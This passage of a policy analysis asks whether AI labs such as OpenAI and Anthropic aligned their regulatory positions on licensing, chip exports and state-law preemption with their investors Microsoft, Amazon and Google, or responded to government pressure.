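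Microsoft's investment in Anthropic is more complicated because the two companies agreed on the GAIN AI Act before the deal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported their support on 13 November 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), and the investment followed five days later. Anthropic had already lobbied on the bill in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The companies were presumably negotiating by early November, but Anthropic had wanted limits on chips for China all year.

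Anthropic technically passes the test on licensing. In June 2026, seven months after Microsoft invested, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models. That moved Anthropic from +1 to +2, Microsoft's score in 2023. But Microsoft had stopped asking for licences well before it invested, and a month after Anthropic's paper it asked for less than Anthropic had. The two had swapped places, so the gap between their scores was 1 at both dates. Anthropic's stated reason was that its model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, which is a more likely cause than a blueprint Microsoft had published three years earlier.

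After Amazon invested in OpenAI in early 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability shield, endorsed SB 315 and proposed mandatory evaluation. Amazon's views on all three are unknown. The trade association CCIA, which had Amazon as a member in 2024, opposed SB 315, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If Amazon shared CCIA's position, OpenAI moved away from its new investor's view when it endorsed the bill.

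### OpenAI and Microsoft after the tie loosened

OpenAI's and Microsoft's positions did not diverge, at least on licensing, after OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft. The distance between them was still 0 in July 2026, nine months after OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere and three months after Microsoft gave up exclusivity.

This is only slight evidence against the idea that dependence kept the positions aligned. Microsoft kept its stake and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the financial tie had loosened less than the commercial one. Three months is also little time for a policy team to change its positions. The two companies were also responding to the same government. Fortune (2026) reported that both went to Washington in August, along with Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, to review a White House draft on vetting models.

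### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI train large models without Microsoft, Amazon or Google as a partner, so they give some idea of how OpenAI and Anthropic might have behaved on their own. Meta owns its data centres and is known for open-weight models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has since merged with SpaceX, and the merged company now rents computing power to Anthropic, so the comparison is imperfect.

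Meta opposed licensing from the start and mostly continued to do so. At the Senate forum in September 2023, Mark Zuckerberg raised the issue of open and closed models, while most attendees seemed to favour some independent assessment of AI systems, according to Fortune (2023). Meta lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024 and for federal preemption in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026 The Next Web (2026), citing the *New York Times*, described Meta as the holdout on voluntary review before release. Meta's presence at the August meeting suggests that it was softening, although attending did not commit it to anything.

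Musk at first supported AI regulation. He called for a federal department of AI after the 2023 forum (Axios, *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, 2023) and backed SB 1047 when OpenAI and Google opposed it (Hetzner, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, 2024). By the end of 2025, xAI was suing California over a law that requires developers to disclose their training data (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later sued Colorado too, and complained of a "patchwork" of state rules in a statement (quoted in NTD, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado to Block Enforcement*). The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists xAI as having no public stance on preemption, though another coder could reasonably have given it +1.

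There is little to compare on the other two rules. Neither Meta nor xAI has a known position on customer checks. Meta argued against export controls in March 2025, but on open models rather than chips, and it took no position on the GAIN AI Act. No xAI position on chip exports was found.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three agreements together. xAI has no hyperscaler behind it, so the partnerships are not needed to explain why it accepted government testing at the same time as Google and Microsoft.

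The comparison is weaker for OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025. Meta already opposed licensing and could hardly move further. Musk's company did turn against state rules, but its objections came after OpenAI's, and the laws it challenged were not about catastrophic risk.

### Other explanations

Companies with different investors all adapted their arguments to the new administration after it took office in January 2025. Lehane's submission for OpenAI that March opened with a quotation from Trump's order on AI. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found the word "safety" just once in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and nowhere in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute.

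But OpenAI and Microsoft had started to shift before the election, and companies did not always follow the White House afterwards. In September 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks was urging Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported it anyway.

Government action explains the positions taken in the summer of 2026 better than the partnerships do. By early May the administration was reportedly considering clearance of new models before release, and it had renegotiated the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The labs' proposals came in June, and Smith and Hassabis spoke in July. If the resulting policy already amounts to licensing, as the Center for American Progress argues,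 companies that ask for a proper review process may be asking for less government discretion than already exists. The +1 scores for OpenAI and Microsoft in 2026 could therefore reflect a different aim from the +2 scores in 2023, even though both are on the same scale.

The companies all cited competition from China but drew different conclusions from it. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI cited R1 to argue for the right to train on copyrighted material, and Meta cited it to argue against restrictions on open models. Platformer notes that both companies had wanted these policies before DeepSeek was widely known. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons and concluded that the government needed to test models.

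The labs' own growth is harder to assess as an explanation because it could lead to opposite positions. It should make them keener on liability shields and preemption, as OpenAI was in 2025, but also more willing to accept audits and testing, as OpenAI was in 2026. Growth accounts for some agreement outside the four rules. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Amazon and Anthropic both asked for more electricity in their 2025 submissions, as any company running huge data centres would.

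Anthropic's June 2026 framework, released days after the company filed to go public (The American Bazaar (2026)), suggests that growth had not made it very cautious. Developers that complied with the federal rules would not be immune from lawsuits, and preemption would be narrow (Anthropic (2026)). Fines would depend on global revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). They would cover Anthropic but not a start-up, which is close to the kind of rule a purely commercial lab has little reason to support. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic reportedly objected in October to a standing injunction power, and a company can ask for a strong power in general while resisting the first version that might pass.

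The last possibility is that the partners moved towards the labs, and the order of events fits. Microsoft and Google accepted CAISI testing about two years after OpenAI and Anthropic had, and Smith's and Hassabis's statements followed the labs' June proposals. In the one pair that may have converged, Anthropic's move widened the gap with Google by a point and Google closed it by moving two points, so Anthropic did not give way to its investor. But xAI, which had no stake in either lab, signed the same testing agreement at the same time as Google and Microsoft, so government pressure is a simpler explanation than the labs' influence over their partners.
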